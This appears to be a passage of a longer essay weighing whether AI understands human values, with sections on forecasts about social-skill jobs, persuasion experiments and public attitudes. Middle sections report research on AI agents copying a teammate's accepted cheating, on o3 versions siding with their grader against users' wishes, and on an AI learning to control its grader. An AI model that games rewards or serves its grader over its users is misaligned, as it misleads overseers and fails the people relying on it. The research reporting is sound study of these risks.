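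A hypothetical calculation shows why this might be harder. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person but gives an undeserved top score to one plan in a thousand. A planner that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these errors. A planner that considers ten thousand is almost certain to find at least one, and will choose such a plan because its score is so high. The same model may therefore be good enough to use with a weak planner but dangerous to use with one that searches many more plans.

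Barnett answered that Soares was underrating GPT-4, which could handle much subtler questions than what to do about a flat tyre. He also asked who could meet the standard, since it seemed unreasonable to hold GPT-4 to it if ordinary people cannot single out such concepts either. Soares replied that people cannot do it directly, but sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by describing a process for working out what is worth pursuing. He predicted that the next generation of models, if trained only on data from before 1991, would not produce such a proposal on their own, although he considered this only a loose test of the ability.

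In a concession that got less attention, Soares also wrote that he did not think learning human values was "all that hard" if the indirect approach works. He thought the larger problem was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. This is close to what Barnett had said about specification, although Soares denied that it meant he had changed his mind.

### Which disagreements the texts can settle

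The texts show that MIRI's writers are right on the question of understanding. Years before GPT-4, Bostrom and Bensinger both wrote that a superintelligence would know what people meant. Soares wrote in the abstract of his paper on learning values that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Anyone who cites these authors as predicting that machines would never understand human values has misread them.

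The texts also support Barnett's first step. In the same paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his 2017 talk, he said that the critical work was mostly designing a good way for machines to learn values and making sure that the system then pursued those values. Bensinger replied to Barnett that MIRI had never considered a usable function for judging outcomes an important part of the problem. That is hard to reconcile with Soares's talk, unless Bensinger meant a function that judges outcomes only as well as an ordinary person does.

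The early texts say much less about machines that understand people well but are not yet powerful enough to be dangerous. Bensinger's 2013 argument assumed that developers would have to set a machine's goals before it understood anything. But language models learn a great deal about human values before developers train them to behave in a particular way, so developers can draw on that knowledge. The early view was wrong on this point, which is the best reason to think that MIRI's writers should have become more optimistic.

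How much more optimistic to be depends on what "human values" means, and quotations can't settle that. One participant in the discussion distinguished two senses. The first is what people say when asked what they value or would do. The second is what people would conclude after learning more and thinking for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition". GPT-4 comes close to a specification of human values in the first sense. Nobody has a specification in the second sense, and an average person's answers would not provide one.

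Barnett had two arguments for using the first sense. First, the 2007 essay refers to describing "all the judgments you would make", which seems to mean the judgements of the person making the wish. Second, MIRI's writers had said that specifying a limited task, such as curing cancer without harming anyone, would be very difficult, though such a task does not require a complete theory of the good. But *Magical Categories* already discussed cases that people would have to argue about before they knew what they thought, so the early writing contains both senses and can be cited for either.

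The choice matters less if AI does not have to run the world. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith is interested in controlling AIs' motivations and options well enough for people to use the AIs' work safely. That is a lower standard than giving a machine all of human morality and letting it pursue those values without limit.

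In 2024, Barnett asked Yudkowsky whether either of two observations would count against his theory. One was a model that matched the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, generally followed instructions as intended, and let people shut it down or change it. The other was that everybody was still alive in an economy where AI did much of the scientific research and had helped develop technology advanced enough to copy a strawberry cell by cell. Both are about what AIs do, and a model's answers to moral questions would not establish either.

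### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Experiments can also show how much a model's behaviour depends on its circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

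The agents usually behaved honestly when they worked alone, so a general inability to follow the rules cannot explain why they cheated after seeing someone else do it. An agent that always cheats, by contrast, may not understand the task or may have no honest way to finish it. Vaid also registered the experiments in advance, so the result is less likely to come from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards.

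The agent's motivation is less clear from this result. An agent that sees a cheat accepted might reasonably conclude that the method is allowed, much as people look to their colleagues to learn which rules matter. It would still be trying to do the task properly, but with a different belief about what counts as proper. However, Vaid also found that rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to keep the agent from cheating. An agent that was only trying to learn the rules should have taken the rejection as a warning. Simple imitation fits better, since a language model tends to continue whatever pattern it has been shown.

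Imitation would still be a problem for Barnett's hope that a model's good judgement can guide its actions. Asking agents, while they cheat, whether their method is legitimate would show whether they are acting against a standard they can state. An agent that said no and cheated anyway would know the standard but not follow it. If it said yes, its judgement would have changed along with its behaviour, and the same model would be a poor judge of other agents in that situation.

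### Models that side with the grader

A model that pleases its users may be aiming to serve them or to score well with the process that grades its answers. Both aims usually produce the same behaviour in training, so ordinary good behaviour cannot show which one the model has. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which side it took. Later versions sided more with the grader.

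This design tests motivation more directly than Vaid's. The researchers supplied the beliefs about what each side wanted, so the model is unlikely to have acted against users' wishes out of ignorance. Comparing stages of one run also links the change to training. However, later versions may have absorbed the new beliefs more thoroughly, which would make their choices look more decisive. The study also covers only one model, which had no safety training, so it cannot show how strongly the tendency affects models that the public uses.

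The finding bears on the argument between Bensinger and his critic about whether training corrects bad preferences. The critic was right that developers can reward good behaviour, but in practice they reward whatever the grader rates highly. Over this run, the model moved towards what the grader rated highly where that differed from good behaviour.

It also affects the most natural use of Barnett's proposal, which is to have a language model with good moral judgement grade another AI during training. Yudkowsky had warned that any such judge has to be a physical thing, like a person pressing a button, and that a powerful AI might learn to control the button. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and people can use other software to help. The o3 results suggest that a better judge would not be enough by itself, because an AI could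 learn to get good grades without adopting the values they are based on. The results do not show a model seizing control of its grader.

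## Forecasts with dates, and jobs that need social skill

A forecast with a date is easier to check than a claim that machines will never do something, because its error can be measured in years. Economists and consultants have made many such forecasts about work, and some expected social skill to protect jobs for decades. They asked whether a machine could do the work well enough to replace a person, not whether it would feel anything or share anyone's values.

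### How Frey and Osborne measured social skill

The best-known of these forecasts is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that avoided three "bottlenecks": handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence. It predicted that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated, but persuasion would not. Computers were unlikely to take over occupations that required any of these three abilities "over the next decade or two", meaning by sometime between 2023 and 2033.

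To measure social intelligence, Frey and Osborne used four features from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that rates what each occupation requires:

- social perceptiveness, or noticing how others react and understanding why
- negotiation, or bringing people together to settle their differences
- persuasion, or getting others to change their minds or behaviour
- assisting and caring for others, which includes medical attention and emotional support

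Five other features covered creativity and physical work. With a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne then labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not, and they labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. A statistical program learned from these 70 how to turn the nine ratings into a single score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability:

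*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The program then estimated the probability for all 702 occupations.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and scoring it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that their labels followed a consistent pattern. If they were wrong about how hard persuasion is for a machine, the program would have learned the same mistake and applied it to every occupation that involves persuasion. The O\*NET ratings could not correct this mistake because they measure how much of a skill a job demands from a person.

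Frey and Osborne based their doubts that machines would soon have social skill on the technology of the time. Programs could not reliably recognise emotion in real time, and were even worse at responding to it. Chatbots in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, still failed to convince the judges that they were human. Frey and Osborne blamed this on the programs' lack of common-sense knowledge, which someone would have to supply but which people find hard to put into words.

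That is close to the old assumption that a computer can only follow rules somebody has written. The same paper describes a case where that assumption had already failed. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Frey and Osborne understood that data could replace rules in driving, but they did not foresee that ordinary writing could supply much of the common sense a chatbot needs.

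### Frey's later statements

In 2019, Frey still held that machines could not yet compete with people in negotiation, persuasion or care (Todd, 2019, *The Jobs Robots Can't Do (At Least Not Yet)*). He also complained that many readers had taken the 2013 estimates to mean that all the jobs at risk would disappear within 10 to 20 years. The 2013 paper supports him, since it says it makes no attempt to forecast how the mix of occupations will change. However, its statement about social intelligence had a time limit, so events can prove that part wrong.

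After ChatGPT appeared, Frey and Osborne wrote a reappraisal for the *Brown Journal of World Affairs*. Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts* quotes Frey as saying that AI would continue to surprise people, but that "in the absence of major breakthroughs" the bottlenecks identified in 2013 would still limit automation for the foreseeable future. The researchers expected companies, for the time being, to use generative AI only where mistakes would do little harm, as in customer service. An article on the University of Oxford website repeats the forecast and adds that many jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest generative AI. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

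The new version is harder to refute than the 2013 one because "the foreseeable future" has no end date, and a defender could call any system that overcame a bottleneck a major breakthrough. The 2013 version is therefore the better one to test.

### McKinsey's dates for social and emotional skill

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, attached years to particular abilities. In 2017 it asked when technology would reach human-level performance in each of a list of capabilities, three of them social: sensing what people feel, reasoning about it, and responding in a suitable way. It revised the dates in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* gives these approximate years:

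| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 years earlier |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 years earlier |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 years earlier |

McKinsey's chart shows a range for each capability. These single years come from the chart's written description, which calls them "median estimates" without making clear what point in the range they mark. They are probably not the earliest dates. For understanding language, the description gives 2055 as the 2017 estimate, but McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* says that in 2017 the institute considered 2027 the earliest year technology might match the median person. If the ranges for social skills were similarly wide, the 2017 forecast was much vaguer than the table suggests.

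McKinsey expected generative AI to match the median person at most of the capabilities by 2030 and to compete with the top quarter of people at all of them before 2040. In an opinion piece for Deseret News, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute took the new dates to mean that AI would probably be better than three-quarters of workers at these "soft skills" by the mid-2030s.

Even after the revision, McKinsey expected social skills to arrive later than most other capabilities. It moved its date for creativity from about 2048 to 2023 and for understanding language from about 2055 to 2025, but left all three social capabilities in the 2030s. It also narrowed the gap between its early and late scenarios for automation, which it attributed to greater confidence. Having just moved several dates by 17 years or more, it had some reason to widen the gap instead.

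### Scoring one forecast

McKinsey's 2017 date for social and emotional reasoning can be scored in four steps.

1. **Claim.** Technology will reach human level at around 2050.
2. **Threshold.** "Human level" has to mean something measurable. One reasonable choice is a higher average score than people get on tests that ask what someone feels and how best to respond.
3. **Evidence.** By January 2025, six language models had averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 62% for the higher-scoring of the two human groups.
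4. **Error.** 2050 − 2025 = 25, so the forecast was about 25 years too late. The 2023 revision, which gave 2033, was about 8 years too late.

These errors are minimums, because earlier models might have passed the same threshold if someone had tested them. McKinsey could reply that its range probably began well before 2050, which would reduce the error for 2017.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. McKinsey compared technology with people on the business tasks workers have to do, and answering multiple-choice questions about a stranger's feelings is not one of them. A manager has to notice that an employee is upset, remember what happened last month, choose a moment to raise it and deal with the consequences. Models have also done much worse when they had to read emotion from a voice or a video, although that skill belongs partly under sensing.

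Suppose that only doing the job counts, and that no system does it before 2027. The 2017 estimate can then be at most 23 years too late, and it will be exactly right if machines take until 2050. The 2023 estimate can be at most 6 years too late and may turn out to be too early. Forecasters who want a definite score have to name the test in advance, because the choice of threshold determines whether these two forecasts are clear misses or still open.

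### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Frey and Osborne named persuasion as something machines would not soon do, and there is now good evidence on this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI models and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

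| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, so the rows imply slightly different totals for AI.)

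The researchers gave the human debaters a good chance to outperform the AI. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the average for AI.

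The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered less, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

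This makes it harder to judge Frey and Osborne's forecast, which classed persuasion as a form of social intelligence. The models seem to have won mainly by supplying information faster than anyone can type, which requires little insight into the other person. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Frey and Osborne may have been wrong about persuasion because it takes less social intelligence than they thought, at least in writing. Still, a model that equals champion debaters at the debaters' own speed is well above the level Frey and Osborne expected.

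The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

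Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

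The forecast that machines would not soon be able to persuade people has failed as a claim about performance, within the "decade or two" it covered. It is less clear whether it has failed as a claim about jobs. The participants were taking a paid survey and had agreed to read the messages, whereas a canvasser in the street first has to get someone to stop. The canvassers in the experiments also had to type, which removed whatever advantage they get from a face and a voice. The longer of Frey and Osborne's two time limits ends in 2033.

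### Negotiation

Evidence on negotiation is more mixed, partly because bargaining combines social skill with calculation. The best-known result comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private conversation. In 2022, Meta researchers entered a program called Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice its human opponents' average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

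Cicero combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves, so it might win with little help from its conversation. To examine this, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, mainly through strategy, but it was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading.

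A prediction that machines would lose negotiations was therefore wrong about Diplomacy, though Cicero was poor at the social part, as some might have predicted. Cicero is much older than the models that beat the debaters, so its weakness at persuasion is a poor guide to what current models can do. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a known number of points, whereas the parties in a pay dispute or a divorce may not agree on what they are bargaining over.

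### Call centres and care work

Even if machines can do tasks that need social skill, employment in jobs built on those tasks may not fall. Todd cites the economist James Bessen on bank tellers in the United States, whose numbers rose nearly in step with the number of cash machines. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the tellers spent more time dealing with customers.

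McKinsey's forecasts allow for a similar delay between when technology can do a task and when companies use it, because companies have to build the systems and the systems have to cost less than the workers. In 2023 it estimated that technology could already automate activities taking up 60–70% of employees' time, but it did not expect half of all work to be automated until sometime between 2030 and 2060.

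Call centres are a place to look for early effects of automation, because the work is conversation and needs no physical presence. McKinsey named customer operations as one of four areas that together account for about 75% of the value generative AI could deliver. It also expected companies to automate work later in lower-wage countries, such as India, because replacing a lower-paid worker saves less money. Call-centre jobs may therefore last longer there than in richer countries, even if the same models are available in both.

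In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected automation in call centres, and described a speech-recognition service said to cost 60–80% less than an outsourced call centre. A fall in call-centre employment would therefore not count against their forecast. Many calls, such as those about a lost password, need little negotiation or sympathy. AI may help staff with the more difficult ones. Orrell cites a Stanford study in which an AI assistant greatly improved the work of less skilled customer service agents, largely by helping them handle frustrated callers.

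Care work is a poor test of whether needing social skill protects jobs from automation, because it depends on two of the bottlenecks at once. A care assistant who comforts a confused patient may also have to lift him, wash him and find his glasses in a crowded room. If care homes keep hiring people, that may be because robots cannot do the lifting. McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI had raised the share of work that technology could automate by 39 percentage points for educators but only 9 for health aides and similar workers. A fairer test would compare care jobs that are mostly talking, such as telephone counselling, with those that are mostly physical help.

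### Marcus's bets on films and novels

In 2022, Elon Musk suggested that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against this (Marcus, 2022), with five conditions he had worked out with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI met three of them. One was to watch films and accurately describe what was going on, including the characters' identities, conflicts and motivations. Another was to do something similar with novels. Musk did not take up the offer at the time.

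Miles Brundage, who had argued in 2014 that machine ethics could never guarantee good behaviour, accepted a later version of the bet. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges accepted by both men will decide, and it may count a task nobody has attempted if a system could do it at reasonable cost.

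In the film task, the system must watch a mainstream film it has never seen, without reading reviews, and follow the plot twists. It must "know when to laugh", and summarise the film without spoilers or inventing anything. It must also answer questions about who the characters are, what conflicts and motives they have, and how these change. For novels, its answers must go beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people.

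This is a demanding test of theory of mind, because a character's motives may become clear only over two hours and the audience has to work out which details matter. High scores on short written stories do not show that a system can pass it. But the task also tests things that have little to do with understanding people, so a system that explained every motive correctly but invented one minor scene would fail. Whether a system knows when to laugh is also hard to judge, since people in the same cinema laugh at different moments.

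The bet was still open in December 2026, with a little over a year to run. In an early snapshot from January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. The same page showed a 99% chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. The forecasters evidently expected Marcus to win because of other tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-standard books and making Nobel-standard discoveries. Those odds are nearly two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

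Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. A system could succeed at both the film and novel tasks and still fall short of the eight required in the main bet, so a win for Marcus would not show that AI fails to understand characters.

### Optimists who were too early

Forecasters have also predicted abilities too early, often missing by more years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. Machines still could not do every kind of work in 2026, 41 years after his 1985 deadline. His error is already larger than the 25 years in the least favourable score for McKinsey.

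Simon had made a narrower prediction with Allen Newell in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 29 years late. Chess has agreed rules for who wins, so that prediction was easy to check. "Any work a man can do" includes nursing, selling and settling disputes, and Simon did not say how anyone would check whether a machine could do them.

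Recent optimists have also been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 as "mostly false", but notes that the uneven abilities of current systems make the forecast hard to judge. Frey and Osborne expected truck driving to be automated soon, but thirteen years later most trucks still have a driver. Meanwhile, language models have beaten professional canvassers at persuasion.

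The dates may be based more on habit than on evidence. Armstrong and his co-authors analysed past predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. Simon's prediction that machines would do everything within twenty years falls in that range. So does the upper limit of the "decade or two" in which Frey and Osborne thought machines would not learn to persuade.

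## What the public thought machines could not do

Many ordinary people share the view of the economists who expected social skill to protect jobs. Since 2007, psychologists have asked people what kind of mind a machine has and what work they would trust it to do. Most of these studies asked about the machines of the day, so the answers are closer to reports of what machines do not do yet than to arguments that they never could. The answers also often mix the belief that a machine cannot do a job well, which better machines can refute, with the belief that it should not do the job even if it can.

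### Two dimensions of mind

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, several adults, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity or one personal judgement. In one, people judged which of two characters was more capable of feeling pain.

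The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. The 18 capacities fell along two dimensions, which they called experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People credited God with much agency but little experience, and Kismet with some agency but very little experience.

The table gives the loadings of five capacities. A loading shows how closely a capacity follows a dimension, and 1 is the maximum.

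| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling afraid | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Feeling pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Understanding how others feel | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Telling right from wrong and trying to do right | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Remembering things | 0.33 | 0.91 |

People's ratings of who understands emotions therefore followed their ratings of memory more closely than their ratings of fear. This is some evidence that the public did not assume that recognising feelings in others requires having them. But with only 13 characters, one unusual character can have a large influence on the result. God may be such a character, since many believers think God understands people without ever being hungry or afraid. The sample was also unrepresentative, since most respondents were American and found the survey through psychology websites.

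The two dimensions also matter for moral judgement. When respondents imagined that two characters had each caused a death, they tended to think the one with more agency deserved more punishment. They found it more painful to imagine harming the character with more experience. If people apply this pattern to machines, they may blame a machine for harm without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

Newer studies suggest that the pattern has changed less than the machines have. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) applied the same approach to current AI systems, and participants considered the highest-rated one about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, people rated language models highest on thinking, lower on emotion, and lowest on bodily capacities. Short videos presenting the models as companions raised these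 ratings, so the ratings depend partly on how the models are described.

### Jobs for thinking and jobs for feeling

Since people saw machines as able to think but not feel, they might be expected to accept robots more readily in jobs that require thinking than in jobs that require feeling. Waytz and Norton (2014) tested this in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 103 workers rated how comfortable they were with robotic programs taking over their own tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, their comfort averaged 3.17 for tasks that involve thinking and 2.57 for those that involve feeling. Both figures are below the midpoint, so on average the workers were uncomfortable with the idea in either case.

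The description of a job could affect people's comfort with robots as much as the job itself. In the third experiment, 54 people read about six occupations, including heart surgeon and accountant. The researchers described each occupation as mainly emotional to some participants and as mainly intellectual to others. Comfort averaged 3.34 for the emotional descriptions and 4.01 for the intellectual ones.

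Workers in the first experiment said whether the change concerned, disturbed or threatened them and whether it was a good idea, so their answers do not establish that they expected robots to fail at emotional work. A worker who was certain that robots would fail would have less reason to feel threatened. The second experiment, with 266 workers, combined ratings of whether the change would "be effective" and whether it was wise into a single score, which cannot separate doubts about robots' ability from other objections.

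Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) came closer to measuring doubts about ability in *Let the Machine Decide*. They ran online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithm version. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. The click rates don't show why people clicked or didn't, and some may find it unromantic to let software choose a partner.

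In another, more informative experiment, participants relied less on an algorithm to predict a stock index when the researchers described share prices as driven by feelings and intuition rather than by numbers. This difference disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms could create art and understand emotions. At least part of the distrust therefore came from a belief about what algorithms can do, which people gave up when they read evidence against it.

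Castelo and colleagues already called the belief that algorithms lack soft skills "increasingly inaccurate". One of their examples, identifying emotion from faces, was premature, given the doubts Barrett and colleagues raised the same year. Language models' later scores on written emotional intelligence tests are better evidence for Castelo's claim.

### Moral decisions by machines

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked whether machines should be allowed to make moral decisions, rather than whether they could. Participants read about a decision made by a person or a computer, then rated whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. The table gives average acceptability on a scale from 1 to 5.

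| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

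People objected to the computer even when its decision turned out well. Its rating after saving the child was no higher than the doctor's rating after the child died. (Those two figures come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions, so the exact gap between them means little.)

But participants could have thought the computer's one good outcome was luck. Bigman and Gray addressed this in a later study by telling 201 people the success rates. When the doctor and the computer each succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% chose the computer, a result that doubts about its ability cannot easily explain. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% accepted a failure rate five times as high to keep the decision with a person.

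The comparison had to be obvious to have this effect. When each participant rated only one decision-maker, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no significant difference to how acceptable the computer seemed.

People were more willing to let a computer advise than to let it decide. Of 100 participants choosing who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's recommendation.

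The computer's apparent lack of feeling explains some of the aversion. In the parole study, participants gave it 1.20 out of 5 for experience, compared with 3.70 for the human committee, and low ratings for both experience and agency partly explained their objections. But when the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may be unnerving. The manipulation was also weak, raising the computer's experience rating only from 1.14 to 1.95.

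### Moving the standard

If people value what machines lack, their values may shift as machines improve. The Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began to suspect this when a program was beating top players at the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing the news tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*).

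Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human and included having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, which all resemble items on Turing's list. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second ten.

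About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. They did not rate the shared ones lower, although the researchers had expected them to. Further experiments produced the same result, including one that simply told participants AI was improving.

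These experiments show that news about machines can change what people emphasise about themselves, even when the news contains nothing new about love or morality. They do not show people rejecting a test because a machine has passed it, because participants rated what is essential to being human, not what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent or moral, and they considered logic as essential as before. Some may also have taken "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart", in which case it was sensible to give more weight to the attributes machines lack.

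People can also have good reasons to raise the standard for machines. Deep Blue won at chess largely by searching huge numbers of positions, and it could do almost nothing else. People who had thought championship chess required general intelligence learned that it didn't, and they were right to ask for a different test. Similarly, Ullman's transparent bag was a reasonable new test because a shortcut was enough to pass the original. A critic who can explain what the old test missed is correcting a mistake, rather than protecting a conclusion by always pointing to the next thing machines have not done.

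Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In their article for SPSP, a society for social psychologists, they ask whether regular users still feel threatened. Later research suggests that the reaction can be the opposite. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people who had been introduced to language models rated their own minds more highly but considered mental attributes less uniquely human. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when people saw a humanlike mind in a machine with social and emotional skills, they judged people, particularly employees, to be less human and treated them worse.

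### Belief and use in 2026

Many people now use chatbots for the kind of support that earlier participants were reluctant to accept from machines. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Only 4% of all adults used chatbots for companionship (The Next Web, 2026).

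A RAND Corporation study found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026).

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll from May, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users". But the definition includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, and 32% had discussed their feelings. That is about 10% and 9% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

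The poll also found that 43% of this group agreed that AI understood them as a person, and 36% that it cared about their well-being. Yet 59% agreed that it gave them the support they needed, so at least 23% felt supported without agreeing that it cared. One respondent wrote that AI did not care about them but was "good at making me feel like it does".

The poll offers only indirect evidence about moral advice. Just over half of the group (53%) said they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 26% had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Some of those situations must have involved moral questions, though others probably did not. Asking for such advice is consistent with Bigman and Gray's results, because the person still makes the decision.

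Public opinion of using chatbots for emotional support is more negative than positive. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them, and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, 36% said hurt and 17% said help. About three in ten were unsure. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they were also the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people (49%, compared with 23% who said they help).

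The young adults who get emotional support from chatbots and those who think chatbots are harmful could be largely different people, since four in five adults under 30 do not get such support. Someone can also believe both that chatbots can comfort people and that they do harm. They might worry because the comfort works, and expect lonely people to stop looking for friends.

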